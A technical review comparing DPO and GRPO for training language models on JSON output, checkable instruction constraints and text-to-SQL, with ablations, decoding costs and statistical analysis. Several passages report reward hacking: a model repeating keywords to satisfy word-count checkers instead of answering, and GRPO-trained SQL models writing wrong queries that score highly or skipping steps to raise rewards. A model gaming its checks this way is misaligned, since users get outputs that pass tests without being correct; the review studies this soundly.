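GRPO beat DPO by 7.2 points in structural accuracy, far more than the margins of 0.9 and 0.5 points reported for the two methods. It also needed little extra memory or training time. Peak memory was 14.2 GB, compared with 13.8 GB for DPO and 22.8 GB for PPO, and training took about 11.2 hours, compared with 9.5 for DPO.

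Structural accuracy is a poor guide to whether a program can use the output, though. In one of the ablations, 85.2 per cent of outputs counted as structurally accurate, but only 68.3 per cent parsed. Some records evidently count as accurate even though they can't be parsed, probably because the measure is based mainly on whether the required keys are present. Software can't read a record unless it is valid, and DPO trailed by 3.7 points on validity.

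### What each run learned from

For DPO, Hu and Wu sampled outputs from the SFT model once and paired valid records with invalid ones. For GRPO, the policy wrote new records throughout training, and each received a reward with five parts:

- 1 point if all required keys appear in the output;
- 1 point if Python's standard JSON parser can read it;
- up to 0.8 points for formatting, of which 0.5 is for a markdown code fence and 0.3 for the label "json";
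- up to 1 point for word overlap with the reference recipe;
- a deduction of 0.1 if the length falls outside set limits.

The sum gives extra weight to the keys and the parser check. Adding up the parts before comparing answers also has the drawback that Liu and colleagues identified. The DPO pairs carried much less information, because a chosen record had to be valid but the labels did not favour one whose ingredients matched the reference.

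The ablations show how much this matters.

| Training | JSON validity | Structural accuracy | Content accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on valid–invalid pairs | 88.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| GRPO, full reward | 92.1 | 89.7 | 84.5 |
| GRPO without the parser reward | 68.3 | 85.2 | 83.0 |
| GRPO without the key reward | 90.5 | 45.6 | 85.0 |
| GRPO without the formatting reward | 88.2 | 87.1 | 84.2 |

Removing the parser reward lowered GRPO's validity by 24 points, to 20 points below DPO's and slightly below the SFT model's. Removing the key reward lowered its structural accuracy by 44 points, to 37 points below DPO's. Each drop was several times GRPO's lead over DPO on that measure with the full reward.

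The PPO run suggests the same thing. Hu and Wu hypothesise that DPO's pairwise objective is worse at finding valid structures than GRPO's "group-based exploration with dense, shaped rewards". But PPO doesn't compare answers within a group, and it came within 0.7 points of GRPO on every measure, presumably with the same reward. GRPO's advantage over DPO may therefore come from its fresh samples, its richer reward, or both, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. DPO could have used both, by ranking newly sampled records by total reward. Studies of instructions with checkable constraints come closer to giving DPO and GRPO the same signal.

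The formatting reward gives 0.5 points for a markdown fence, which is a line of three backticks before and after the record. Python's JSON parser rejects any text that begins with backticks, so under the formulas as written, an output can't earn both this reward and the 1 point for validity. The training program probably strips the fence before parsing. If the two rewards had competed, removing the formatting reward should have raised validity, but it lowered validity by 3.9 points. A developer whose software passes the raw output to a parser should leave out the formatting reward.

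Other details call for caution. The paper expands GRPO as "Gradient Regularized Policy Optimization", although its algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization. Its limitations section lists PPO with LoRA as a missing baseline, yet the results include PPO. It gives the training set size as about 500 samples, but 42 samples a minute for 11.2 hours comes to roughly 28,000. Several entries in the reference list look like placeholders, including one by "J. Smith and A. Doe". I would not put much weight on a gap of a few points from this paper alone, though none of these problems shows that the main results are wrong.

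### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding beat every trained model in the experiment on structure, and it needs no training. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure as a loop. It would apply, for example, when a schema requires a whole number of servings and the model has so far written `{"servings": `.

1. The decoding engine updates a parser with the text so far. The parser's state now requires a whole number.
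2. The engine works out which tokens in the model's vocabulary could continue a valid record. "4" and "6" could, while "four" could not.
3. The model computes a probability for every token as usual, for example 0.6 for "four", 0.3 for "4" and 0.1 for "6".
4. The engine sets the blocked tokens to zero and rescales the others, so "4" gets 0.75 and "6" gets 0.25.
5. The engine samples a token, appends it and starts again. It allows the token that ends the output only once the record is complete.

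The second step is the slow one, because a vocabulary can contain more than 100,000 tokens. *XGrammar* (2024), which describes a widely used engine, reports less than 40 microseconds per token for JSON schemas. According to *XGrammar-2* (2026), the original engine achieves this by working out in advance which tokens the grammar always accepts or always rejects at a given point, so it only has to check the rest during generation. The grammar must therefore be compiled beforehand, which is awkward when each request has its own schema, but a recipe application has only one.

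Hu and Wu argue for training partly on the basis of speed. They found constrained decoding with Outlines, an open-source library, up to six times slower than ordinary generation. Geng and colleagues measured a smaller slowdown. On five collections of schemas, Outlines took two to three times as long per token as the unconstrained model, plus between 3.5 and 8 seconds to compile each schema. For a record of 100 tokens under a schema with 10 to 30 fields, their median figures add up to about 8 seconds with Outlines and 1.7 without, so Outlines takes nearly five times as long. Almost half of the 8 seconds is compilation, which an application with one fixed schema does only once.

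Other engines are much faster. In the same tests, the Guidance library took 6 to 9 milliseconds per token, compared with 15 to 17 for the unconstrained model. It can be faster than ordinary generation because a schema often leaves only one possible continuation, such as the rest of a required field name. An engine can then accept the token without running the model, as *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) explains. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested JSON constraints in version 0.23 of vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. Verma had predicted that throughput would at least halve, but generation slowed by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.27. With current engines, speed is a weak reason to train a model to write valid JSON.

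The effect of constrained decoding on accuracy is less settled. Geng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B grade-school mathematics problems and required a JSON object with the reasoning in one field and the answer in another. Accuracy was 80.1 per cent without constraints and between 81.6 and 83.8 per cent with them, depending on the engine. Verma tested the same model on 200 problems from the same collection, and accuracy fell from 80.5 per cent when the prompt only asked for JSON to 55.2 per cent when the engine enforced it. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. One possible explanation is the schema, since a model that has no room to reason before its answer will do worse, but neither experiment tests this. Developers have to measure the effect for their own model and schema. In the recipe experiment the effect was small, with content accuracy at 80.0 per cent after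 SFT and 79.5 per cent with constrained decoding.

The engine also guarantees valid output only for schemas that it handles fully. Geng and colleagues tested schemas with 100 to 500 fields and got compliant output for 41 per cent of them with Guidance, 3 per cent with Outlines and 13 per cent with the unconstrained model. Many of Outlines' failures came from the time limits of 40 seconds for compilation and 40 seconds for generation.

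Training may still help with difficult schemas. *DACA-GRPO* (2026) concerns diffusion language models, which fill in text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. On simple JSON tests, such a model followed 88 to 96 per cent of schemas before reinforcement learning and nearly all of them afterwards. On medium-sized schemas, an existing GRPO variant reached 69.4 per cent, and the paper's changes to it raised this to 81.1. But a model trained on one schema may fail on a new one, as Hu and Wu acknowledge, while a constrained decoder needs only the new schema.

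### Valid records with wrong content

A decoder that enforces a schema can guarantee that a recipe's number of servings is a whole number, but not that the number is correct. Verma measured format and correctness separately on tool calls, in which a model must name the right function and supply the right arguments. Without enforcement, all the calls from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were well formed, but only about 55 per cent were correct, and enforcing the schema changed neither figure. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of well-formed calls from 84.5 to 100 per cent and the share of correct ones from 52.0 to 57.5 per cent. Verma thinks most of this small gain in correctness came from calls that had the right content but were badly formatted.

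GRPO can have the same limitation. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) describes a model with half a billion parameters that followed a required answer template 99.5 per cent of the time after GRPO, but none of its answers matched the reference on any of three datasets. GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern in the recipe experiment. Without training on the task, it scored highest on content accuracy (88.0 per cent) and lowest on structural accuracy (45.5 per cent).

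Most of the recipe table therefore matters little to a developer who can use constrained decoding, because the decoder would bring the DPO and GRPO models to nearly the same validity. The result that still matters is content accuracy, where GRPO led DPO by 84.5 to 82.0 per cent. GRPO's reward included overlap with the reference recipe, which is also part of the content score, and DPO's pairs did not. Hu and Wu propose combining a trained model with a light constraint during generation. Comparing DPO and GRPO under that arrangement would show which of them improves content accuracy, which the decoder can't do.

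### Why near-identical pairs trouble DPO

A valid record and an invalid one may differ by a single bracket, and training on such a pair with DPO can make both less probable, even though the label is certain. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. With $\beta=0.1$, log-ratios of −2 for the valid record and −6 for the invalid one lower the loss from 0.693 to 0.513, although the valid record is now only about a seventh as probable as under the reference model. The lost probability has gone to other outputs, which may or may not be valid.

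Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show why similar answers encourage this. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability, that is, the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and let $g_l$ be the same for the rejected answer. A DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w-g_l$. For a small step, the two log-probabilities change by approximately

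$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\right),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)\approx C\left(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\right),$$

where $C$ is a positive number. The product $g_w\cdot g_l$ is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. Take $\|g_w\|^2=4$ and $\|g_l\|^2=9$. If the product is 1, the chosen answer gains $3C$ and the rejected one loses $8C$, as intended. If it is 5, the chosen answer loses $C$ and the rejected one loses $4C$. The gap still grows by $3C$, so the loss still falls. Yuan and colleagues found that the product tends to grow as the answers share more tokens. They also often found the rejected answer's gradient to be the larger of the two, which is the case in which both probabilities fall.

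The chosen and rejected JSON records contain the same tokens in the same context up to their first difference, so the terms for those tokens cancel exactly in the DPO loss. If the only error is a missing bracket at the end, DPO does not directly raise the probability of the ingredients and steps that the model got right.

Pal and colleagues reported in 2024 that chosen answers lost probability on datasets whose pairs had a small edit distance, meaning that the two answers differed by only a few changes. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the effect "likelihood displacement" and showed that it does not require long answers or large datasets. They trained Llama-3-8B on one prompt at a time to prefer the answer "Yes" to "No". In the worst stretch of training, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 on average. Much of that probability went to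 variants such as "yes", which is harmless in conversation but would break a schema that accepts only one spelling. In one of the worse cases, the probability of "Yes" rose when they trained a smaller model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never".

Razin and colleagues also found the effect on a realistic task, when they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. Both answers were refusals for more than 70 per cent of the prompts, and the model's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent after training.

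They disagree with Pal and colleagues about what makes a pair risky. Across subsets of 512 pairs, edit distance did not predict how much probability the chosen answers lost, so a one-character difference between two records does not by itself prove that the pair will do harm. A score based on the model's hidden embeddings, the vectors in which it represents the text so far, ranked the subsets perfectly by how much probability was lost. To compute the score, they add up these vectors over each answer, take the inner product of the two sums and subtract the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. A higher score means more risk, and scores tend to be higher when the rejected answer is the longer one. This suggests that a record that breaks off halfway is a safer rejected answer than one with an invented extra field.

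Later measurements confirm that the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers can fall together. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) follows a small model, GPT-2 Medium, through 1,000 passes over 100 pairs. The average log-probability fell from −247.2 to −308.3 for chosen answers and from −258.9 to −436.9 for rejected ones. That is far more repetition than a practical run would use, but *DPO-Shift* (2025) also reports a lower average log-probability for chosen answers on a test set after ordinary DPO.

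Hu and Wu's DPO run can't have had a severe case, because validity rose by 16 points. A mild case might have limited the gain, and the log-probabilities of the chosen records during training would show whether one occurred.

### Remedies, and the same effect in GRPO

Pal and colleagues proposed a loss that matches DPO when the chosen answer is at least as probable as it is under the reference model, and adds a penalty when it is not. An SFT term serves the same purpose. It prevented the drop in refusals in the refusal experiment, but Razin and colleagues got a higher refusal rate by discarding the riskiest pairs and keeping only the 5 per cent with the lowest scores on a length-adjusted version of their measure.

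Raising $\beta$ is simpler. With $\beta=0.5$ instead of 0.1, a gap of 0.8 between the log-ratios lowers the loss as much as a gap of 4 did before, so the policy can lower the loss without moving as far from the reference model. In *PrivSTRUCT* (2026), DPO trained Llama 3.1 to pick out headings in privacy policies, a task close to JSON extraction. At the default $\beta$ of 0.1, the model stopped finding meaningful headings, and larger values made it more stable.

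One recent change to DPO looks unsuitable for JSON. In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) leave the most frequent tokens out of the DPO score because they appear about equally in chosen and rejected answers. This raised the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter chat model on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests, from 49.7 to 52.8 per cent. But the excluded tokens include the comma, the colon and the quotation mark, and one of these may be the only difference between the valid and invalid records in a JSON pair.

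GRPO can also lower the probability of correct answers. For each of a set of mathematics questions, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, sampled eight answers, made a single GRPO update, and measured how the probability of the correct answers changed. For some questions it hardly rose, and for others it fell. The smallest changes came where the wrong answers were nearly right, or had the right result in the wrong format. A JSON record with correct content but a missing bracket is this kind of answer, and GRPO penalizes all its tokens equally, including the many it shares with valid records.

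Dropping the penalties raised the probability of correct answers but lowered average performance by 1.3 per cent, so Deng and colleagues instead reduce the penalty on the tokens that most reduce the probability of correct answers. GRPO samples again after each update, a safeguard that an offline DPO run lacks. If valid records have become rarer, the next groups will contain more failures, lowering the average reward.

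## Instructions with checkable constraints

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, compared the methods more fairly than Hu and Wu did in the recipe experiment, where GRPO received a richer signal than DPO. They trained Tülu 3 8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, to follow requests with explicit constraints, such as a maximum number of sentences or a word that the answer must contain. Both methods used the same prompts, constraints and checking functions. GRPO scored higher in every comparison. Its lead was clear on the kinds of constraint that appeared in training, but on new kinds it was small enough to be due to chance.

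### From a checker to a reward or a pair

Each constraint comes from a template with blanks, such as "at most N sentences", and a short Python function returns 1 if the answer complies and 0 if it doesn't. IFEval, the older benchmark, has 25 templates. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 more for training and another 58 for a new benchmark, IFBench, whose constraints never appear in training. Some of these constraints, such as writing two statements for every question, would be hard to enforce with constrained decoding.

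Suppose a prompt asks for a tiramisu recipe of at least 150 words, with no exclamation marks and exactly two paragraphs. Four invented answers might meet or break these constraints as follows.

| Answer | 150 words | No exclamation marks | Two paragraphs | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1.51 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | +0.30 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.90 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.90 |

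For GRPO, Pyatkin and colleagues add up the results of the checks, with optional weights, and compute advantages by comparing the sums within each group. For DPO, the chosen answer must satisfy every constraint and the rejected one must fail at least one. Here only A can be the chosen answer. Without A, DPO would have no pair to train on, even though B is better than C. GRPO would still reinforce B in that case.

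That loss comes from the pairing rule, not from DPO. Yamashita and colleagues paired programs using a rule that also counts partial progress. Here, that rule would give four pairs, with A ranked over each of the others and B over C. It would leave B and D unordered because each passes a check that the other fails.

Partial credit has become common in reinforcement learning on constraints. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using it to train the language model Instella-MoE, while counting only complete success in tests.

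### The scores and their sampling error

Pyatkin and colleagues ran each method from two starting points, Tülu 3 8B after SFT and the same model after an earlier DPO stage. The scores are the percentage of prompts whose unedited answer satisfies every constraint.

| Starting model | Training on constraints | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | DPO | 76.89 | 25.2 |
| After SFT | GRPO | 85.77 | 28.6 |
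| After DPO | DPO | 79.67 | 29.3 |
| After DPO | GRPO | 89.65 | 30.6 |

On IFBench, GRPO leads DPO by 3.4 points when training starts from the SFT model and by 1.3 points when it starts from the DPO model. How much these leads mean depends on the number of test prompts, and the sources disagree about it. The paper and Ai2's *IFBench*, the developers' own dataset page, give 300, while Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* lists 294. This experiment used 294, because 74, 84, 86 and 90 passes out of 294 give the four published percentages, whereas no whole number of passes out of 300 gives 25.2, 28.6 or 30.6. GRPO therefore passed ten more prompts than DPO in the first comparison and four more in the second.

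With 294 prompts, a score near 28 per cent has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and the difference between two independent scores has one of about 3.7. The ten-prompt lead is therefore 0.9 standard errors, and the four-prompt lead is 0.4. The true standard error of the difference may be smaller, because both models answered the same prompts and only prompts that one model passes and the other fails affect the gap. Even so, the ten-prompt lead would reach two standard errors only if there were at most about 25 such prompts. The four-prompt lead would reach two only if there were just four such prompts and GRPO passed all of them.

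The IFEval result is much firmer. With 541 prompts, GRPO's leads of 8.9 and 10.0 points amount to 48 and 54 prompts, or 3.8 and 4.6 standard errors. But the training constraints include IFEval's own templates, so this is an in-domain test. (None of these calculations covers variation between training runs.)

Other choices changed the IFBench score much more than the algorithm did. The paper's best GRPO model trained from the DPO starting point reached 44.6, compared with 30.6 in the controlled comparison. Part of that difference may come from more lenient scoring, since the paper does not label the 44.6 as a strict score.

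### Prompts that yield no pair

To build the DPO data, Pyatkin and colleagues sampled answers from five chat models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The models satisfied every constraint on only 6 to 26 per cent of prompts. Of the fully correct cases, 54 per cent had a single constraint and 2 per cent had five. Most models passed the same easy prompts and failed the same hard ones, which left few prompts with both a chosen and a rejected answer. The final set had 31,751 prompts.

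The paper treats this as an argument for reinforcement learning, which can get a correct score for any prompt, easy or hard. But GRPO gets no training signal when every response in a group gets the same score, so it also wastes the prompts for which DPO can't form a preference pair.

Yamashita and colleagues measured how many groups gave a training signal on the constraint data that Pyatkin and colleagues released, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct and groups of 16. At the start of training, only 17.7 per cent of groups gave a signal when the reward required complete success, compared with 47.7 per cent when the reward was the share of satisfied constraints. They could also form pairs by their rule in 47.7 per cent of groups. Partial credit therefore makes many hard prompts usable for both DPO and GRPO, but it can't provide a signal on prompts that the policy always answers correctly. By the end of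 the GRPO run with partial credit, the policy answered 54 per cent of prompts correctly all 16 times, and only 19 per cent of groups still gave a signal.

GRPO does have one advantage here over training on a fixed, offline set of pairs. It samples new responses as the policy improves, so a prompt that is too hard at first can become useful later.

Another way to use hard prompts is to change them. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, take an answer that fails some constraints, delete those constraints from the prompt, and train on the answer as a success. Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained this way reached 40.5 per cent accuracy on IFBench, compared with 36.9 per cent when trained with partial credit alone.

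### What the comparison left uncontrolled

Pyatkin and colleagues trained models with each method on the same 31,751 prompts that had yielded pairs, so a smaller set of prompts did not put DPO at a disadvantage, but the two setups differed in several other ways.

The DPO answers came from five other models, so they contained mistakes that Tülu 3 8B might never make and good answers that it might rarely produce. GRPO trained on Tülu 3 8B's own current answers. It also used 16 answers per prompt, compared with two for DPO, and gave partial credit.

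The methods also used different amounts of compute. The paper's GRPO runs took about a day for 2,000 steps on eight GPUs and generated 16 new answers per prompt, while DPO generated no answers during training.

DPO's $\beta$ was 5, which is 50 times the default of Rafailov and colleagues. With the ordinary loss, a value this high would tend to keep the policy close to its reference model. A value of 5 would be more reasonable in a variant of DPO that averages the log-ratio over an answer's tokens. The paper does not specify which version it used.

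### Later experiments

Two later studies also favour reinforcement learning, but neither trains DPO on better preference pairs. Zhang, Yao and colleagues always took the chosen answer from GPT-5 and the rejected one from Qwen2.5-7B. DPO on these pairs lowered IFBench accuracy for all three models they trained, by 0.3 to 2.0 points, while reinforcement learning with partial credit raised it by 2.8 to 7.0 points. A policy can learn to tell the chosen answer from the rejected one by GPT-5's style, without learning to count words. On FollowBench, where a language model grades responses to broader instructions, DPO beat reinforcement learning with partial credit for two of the three models, which fits that explanation.

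*STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a replication. Its 31,088 prompts mix constraints that code can check with subjective ones, such as an encouraging tone. Trained on all the prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 79.1 per cent on IFEval and 36.9 per cent on IFBench with DPO, and 81.6 and 41.3 per cent with GRPO. Each gap is about one standard error, and each score comes from a single run.

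They also started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, as Pyatkin and colleagues had. From that model, DPO reached 78.2 on IFEval and 32.9 on IFBench, while GRPO on the checkable constraints alone reached 85.1 and 42.2. Both gaps exceed two standard errors. But the dataset's rejected answers come from prompts with subjective constraints removed or reversed, so the pairs weren't designed to differ on the constraints that IFEval and IFBench test.

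With a DPO-style loss on the subjective constraints, using three rejected answers per prompt instead of one raised Qwen2.5-7B's IFBench score from 34.0 to 38.4. GRPO on the checkable constraints alone reached 37.8. For Tülu, three rejected answers raised the score only to 35.0, compared with 42.2 for GRPO.

Yamashita and colleagues obtained the contrary result. They gave both methods 16 fresh answers per prompt and ran the same checks on them. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 400 steps on Pyatkin and colleagues' data and tested it on 1,983 held-out prompts from the same collection.

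| Training | All constraints satisfied (%), mean ± standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1 |
| GRPO, reward for complete success | 56.4 ± 0.8 |
| GRPO, reward for share satisfied | 57.1 ± 1.7 |
| DPO on all pairs from partial progress | 61.0 ± 0.6 |

DPO led for every number of constraints from one to five. It beat the better GRPO run by 3.9 points, which is about 2.5 standard errors when only variation from the test prompts is counted, and is larger than the variation between runs. This is again an in-domain test, so it is relevant to the IFEval result but not to the IFBench one. The comparison is imperfect because all methods used the same learning rate and the two ways of keeping the policy near its reference model differ in strength. On MulDimIF, another set of constrained prompts, the methods scored about the same, with 89.0 per cent for DPO and 88.3 and 89.1 for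 GRPO.

A DPO loss can evidently match or beat GRPO on familiar kinds of constraints when its pairs come from the policy's own recent answers and include partial progress. The loss function therefore probably doesn't explain most of GRPO's nine- to ten-point lead on IFEval. The source of the pairs is a more likely explanation, though the two experiments also used different models.

### Satisfying the checker at the expense of the answer

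A checker that counts words and keywords does not measure whether the answer is any good. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and also required at least 972 words, several keywords and six highlighted sections. Their GRPO-trained model wrote the highlighted keywords over and over instead of solving the problem.

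The effect also appears in general tests. The DPO version of Tülu 3 8B scored 33.5 on the open-ended requests of AlpacaEval 2, while the best GRPO model trained from it scored 21.3. Mathematics and knowledge scores fell by only one to two points. When GPT-4.1 graded answers to the benchmark prompts with the constraints removed, it also rated the model from before GRPO higher.

Pyatkin and colleagues did not report these tests for their DPO models, so the experiment can't show whether DPO would have done less damage. It might have, because its chosen answers came from ordinary chat models, which are less likely to write lists of keywords.

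To fix this, they add a general reward model, which scores how well the answer serves the request. An answer that earns any reward from the checkers gets 1 extra point if the reward model scores it above 7, and loses 0.5 otherwise. This brought AlpacaEval back to 31.6, but IFEval fell from 92.2 to 86.1 and IFBench from 44.6 to 30. The model had scored 25.5 on IFBench before GRPO, so it lost most of its gain on new constraints, though they describe the scores as slightly lower.

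Training on constraints need not lower general quality. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) combined code checks with a judge model for constraints on style and content, and trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 with GRPO. AlpacaEval rose from 7.9 to 22.0 and IFEval from 68.4 to 84.5. The AlpacaEval gain may be due to the judge model, but it may also be due to the low starting score, since the final score is close to the 21.3 that Pyatkin and colleagues' model fell to from a higher score. This comparison is rough because the two teams' AlpacaEval scores for the same SFT model differ by 4.5 points. Hong and colleagues, who trained on subjective constraints before checkable ones, also found that conversation scores stayed the same or rose.

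Some of the damage may appear only in later training. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained models on constraint checkers and then sampled answers to mathematics problems. The models increasingly began with an answer instead of working step by step, and became less likely to find a correct solution even in 32 attempts. When the team switched one model to GRPO on mathematics, the share of problems with both right and wrong answers among 32 samples fell from 33.6 to 1.6 per cent within 20 steps. By then the model got almost half the problems right every time and about half wrong every time, so GRPO had very little left to learn from. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

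## SQL queries scored by running them

Text-to-SQL systems turn a question in ordinary language into a database query. A program can check the query by running it. Unlike a word count, this tests whether the answer is right. *Reward-SQL* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used this check to train the same model with DPO and with GRPO. The two methods performed almost equally, with 59.6 and 59.7 per cent of questions answered correctly. Other experiments show that DPO does much better when the model writes out its reasoning before the query. GRPO systems usually include such reasoning and some DPO runs have not, which may partly explain GRPO's reputation on SQL.

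### Execution accuracy and false credit

The model receives a question and the database's schema, which lists its tables and columns, and writes a SQL query. Execution accuracy is the share of benchmark questions for which the model's query returns the same result as the benchmark's reference query, even if the two queries look different.

The two most common benchmarks are Spider and BIRD. Spider has 7,000 training questions and 1,034 development questions, which researchers use for testing. BIRD, which is harder, has 9,428 and 1,534. Its databases average about 549,000 rows, compared with about 2,000 in Spider, according to Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*.

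A query can return the right result by coincidence, especially in a small database. Suppose a database contains this table of singers:

| name | country | age |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | France | 41 |
| Bruno | France | 28 |
| Chika | Japan | 25 |

The question is which French singers are over 30. The correct query is `SELECT name FROM singer WHERE country = 'France' AND age > 30`. A model that leaves out the country writes `SELECT name FROM singer WHERE age > 30`. Both queries return Anna, because she is the only singer over 30 in the table and she is French. If the table also had Daichi, a 52-year-old from Japan, the wrong query would return his name too. In an example from *Reward-SQL*, a model trained only with SFT made this kind of mistake when it left out the county in a question about schools in Los Angeles County.

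Test-suite accuracy reduces this false credit. The checker runs both queries on several databases that have the same tables and columns but different contents, and the model's query passes only if the results match every time.

False credit also affects training. If a group of four answers has one correct query, one wrong query that happens to return the right rows, and two that return the wrong rows, GRPO gives the first two the same advantage of +1. DPO may use the lucky query as a chosen answer. Spider provides test suites only for its development questions, so Liu, Li and colleagues warn that preference pairs built from its training questions may have wrong labels. BIRD's large databases make accidental matches less likely, but queries take longer to run on them, and a correct query that times out counts as a failure.

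The reference queries can be wrong too. Before training with GRPO, *Reasoning-SQL* (Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues, 2025) removed 1,402 of BIRD's 9,428 training items because two language models had both flagged them as incorrect.

Constrained decoding helps less with SQL than with JSON, at least in one test. *Optimizing Large Language Models for Robust Domain-Specific Text-to-SQL* (Hampp, Mirylenka and Glass, 2026) used it on 101 questions about business data. Correct queries rose from 7 to 12, but queries that failed to run rose from 15 to 35. Some of these repeated a column name or added conditions until they reached the length limit. Generation also took about ten times as long.

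### DPO and GRPO from one starting model

Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open-weight code model, to build each query in steps. Each step is a common table expression, a named intermediate result that later steps can use. For the question about singers, the model might write:

```sql
WITH french AS (SELECT name, age FROM singer WHERE country = 'France'),
     older AS (SELECT name FROM french WHERE age > 30)
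SELECT name FROM older;
```

They taught the model this format through SFT on 18,015 examples. They also trained a process reward model, which scores each step from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to be correct. The reward for an answer is the average of its step scores, plus 1 if the query returns the right result. A wrong query with step scores of 0.9 and 0.3 gets 0.6, and a right one with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 gets 1.8.

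The team then used these scores to train the same SFT model separately with DPO, GRPO and rejection sampling, which is further SFT on the model's own high-scoring answers. They tested each resulting model on BIRD with a single answer per question, and again with 32 answers per question from which the process reward model picked one.

| Training | Single answer (%) | Best of 32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
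| SFT only | 54.4 | 67.0 |
| SFT, then rejection sampling | 54.0 | 67.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 59.6 | 67.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 59.7 | 68.9 |

With a single answer, DPO and GRPO both gained about five points over SFT, or nearly three standard errors, and differed from each other by one or two of the 1,534 questions. With 32 answers, GRPO led by 1.5 points, which is about 23 questions, or 0.9 standard errors if the two samples were independent.

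DPO and GRPO tied in the single-answer results, although Zhang, Fan and colleagues conclude that online methods consistently outperform offline ones. The tie is more striking because the set-up favoured GRPO in several ways. DPO made one pass over stored pairs, while GRPO made two passes over the questions and sampled eight fresh answers each time. GRPO also used the step scores more fully, because the team scaled the advantage for each step instead of giving the whole answer one value. In an answer with an advantage of −1, a step that scored 0.9 gets −0.1 and a step that scored 0.2 gets −0.8. The only reward information in the DPO loss was which of two whole answers had the higher reward.

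The paper suggests that GRPO did better with 32 answers because its answers were more varied. The choice of reward could also matter, since changing it moved GRPO's 32-answer score by up to 1.6 points, about as much as changing from DPO to GRPO. GRPO reached 67.3 per cent when it used only the process reward model's scores and 68.4 when it used only the execution result. With a single answer, all three versions of the reward gave between 59.2 and 59.9 per cent.

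GRPO also seems to have trained the model to write wrong queries that the process reward model scores highly. After GRPO, 70 per cent of the wrong single answers had high step scores, compared with 54 per cent after DPO and about 54 per cent after SFT. The process reward model still chose well among GRPO's 32 answers, but its scores would be less useful as a warning that a query is wrong.

When the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the step rewards that *DeepSeekMath* uses, its answers kept getting shorter without becoming more accurate. Later steps tend to get lower scores, so the model could increase its reward by leaving steps out.

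### DPO needs written reasoning

The stepwise queries in *Reward-SQL* may have helped DPO. Liu, Li and colleagues applied DPO to ten open models, with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, that wrote only the final query. They first trained each model with SFT on BIRD's reference queries, then sampled 16 queries per question from it, ran them, and paired a correct query with an incorrect one. DPO lowered single-answer accuracy for six of the ten models. The changes ranged from −1.3 to +0.8 points, so they are better evidence that DPO didn't help than that it did harm.

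The team then repeated the experiment with written reasoning. For each training question, GPT-4o-mini was given the reference query and wrote 16 step-by-step solutions, which became the SFT data. As before, the SFT models sampled their own solutions for the DPO pairs. DPO now raised accuracy for all ten models, by 0.8 to 4.5 points.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct show both the gain and a possible reason for it.

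| Output format | Accuracy after SFT (%) | Accuracy after DPO (%) | Queries that fail to run after SFT (%) | Queries that fail to run after DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 58.8 | 59.0 | 2.0 | 19.6 |
| Reasoning, then query | 57.4 | 61.9 | 7.6 | 5.1 |

Part of the 4.5-point gain with reasoning offsets a lower starting score. SFT on bare queries, which needs no reasoning data, is a fairer baseline. Over that baseline, SFT and DPO with reasoning together gained 3.1 points for this model and 0.7 to 4.3 points across the ten models.

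Liu, Li and colleagues attribute DPO's failure on queries without reasoning to reward hacking. In that setting, the average implicit reward of the policy's own answers ($\beta$ times the log-ratio) kept rising after accuracy had started to fall. The policy's queries also became 27 per cent longer, and nearly a fifth of them no longer ran. Accuracy in the table barely changed, so this failure rate may have been measured at a different stage of training or on sampled answers. With reasoning, accuracy and the implicit reward rose together and then levelled off.

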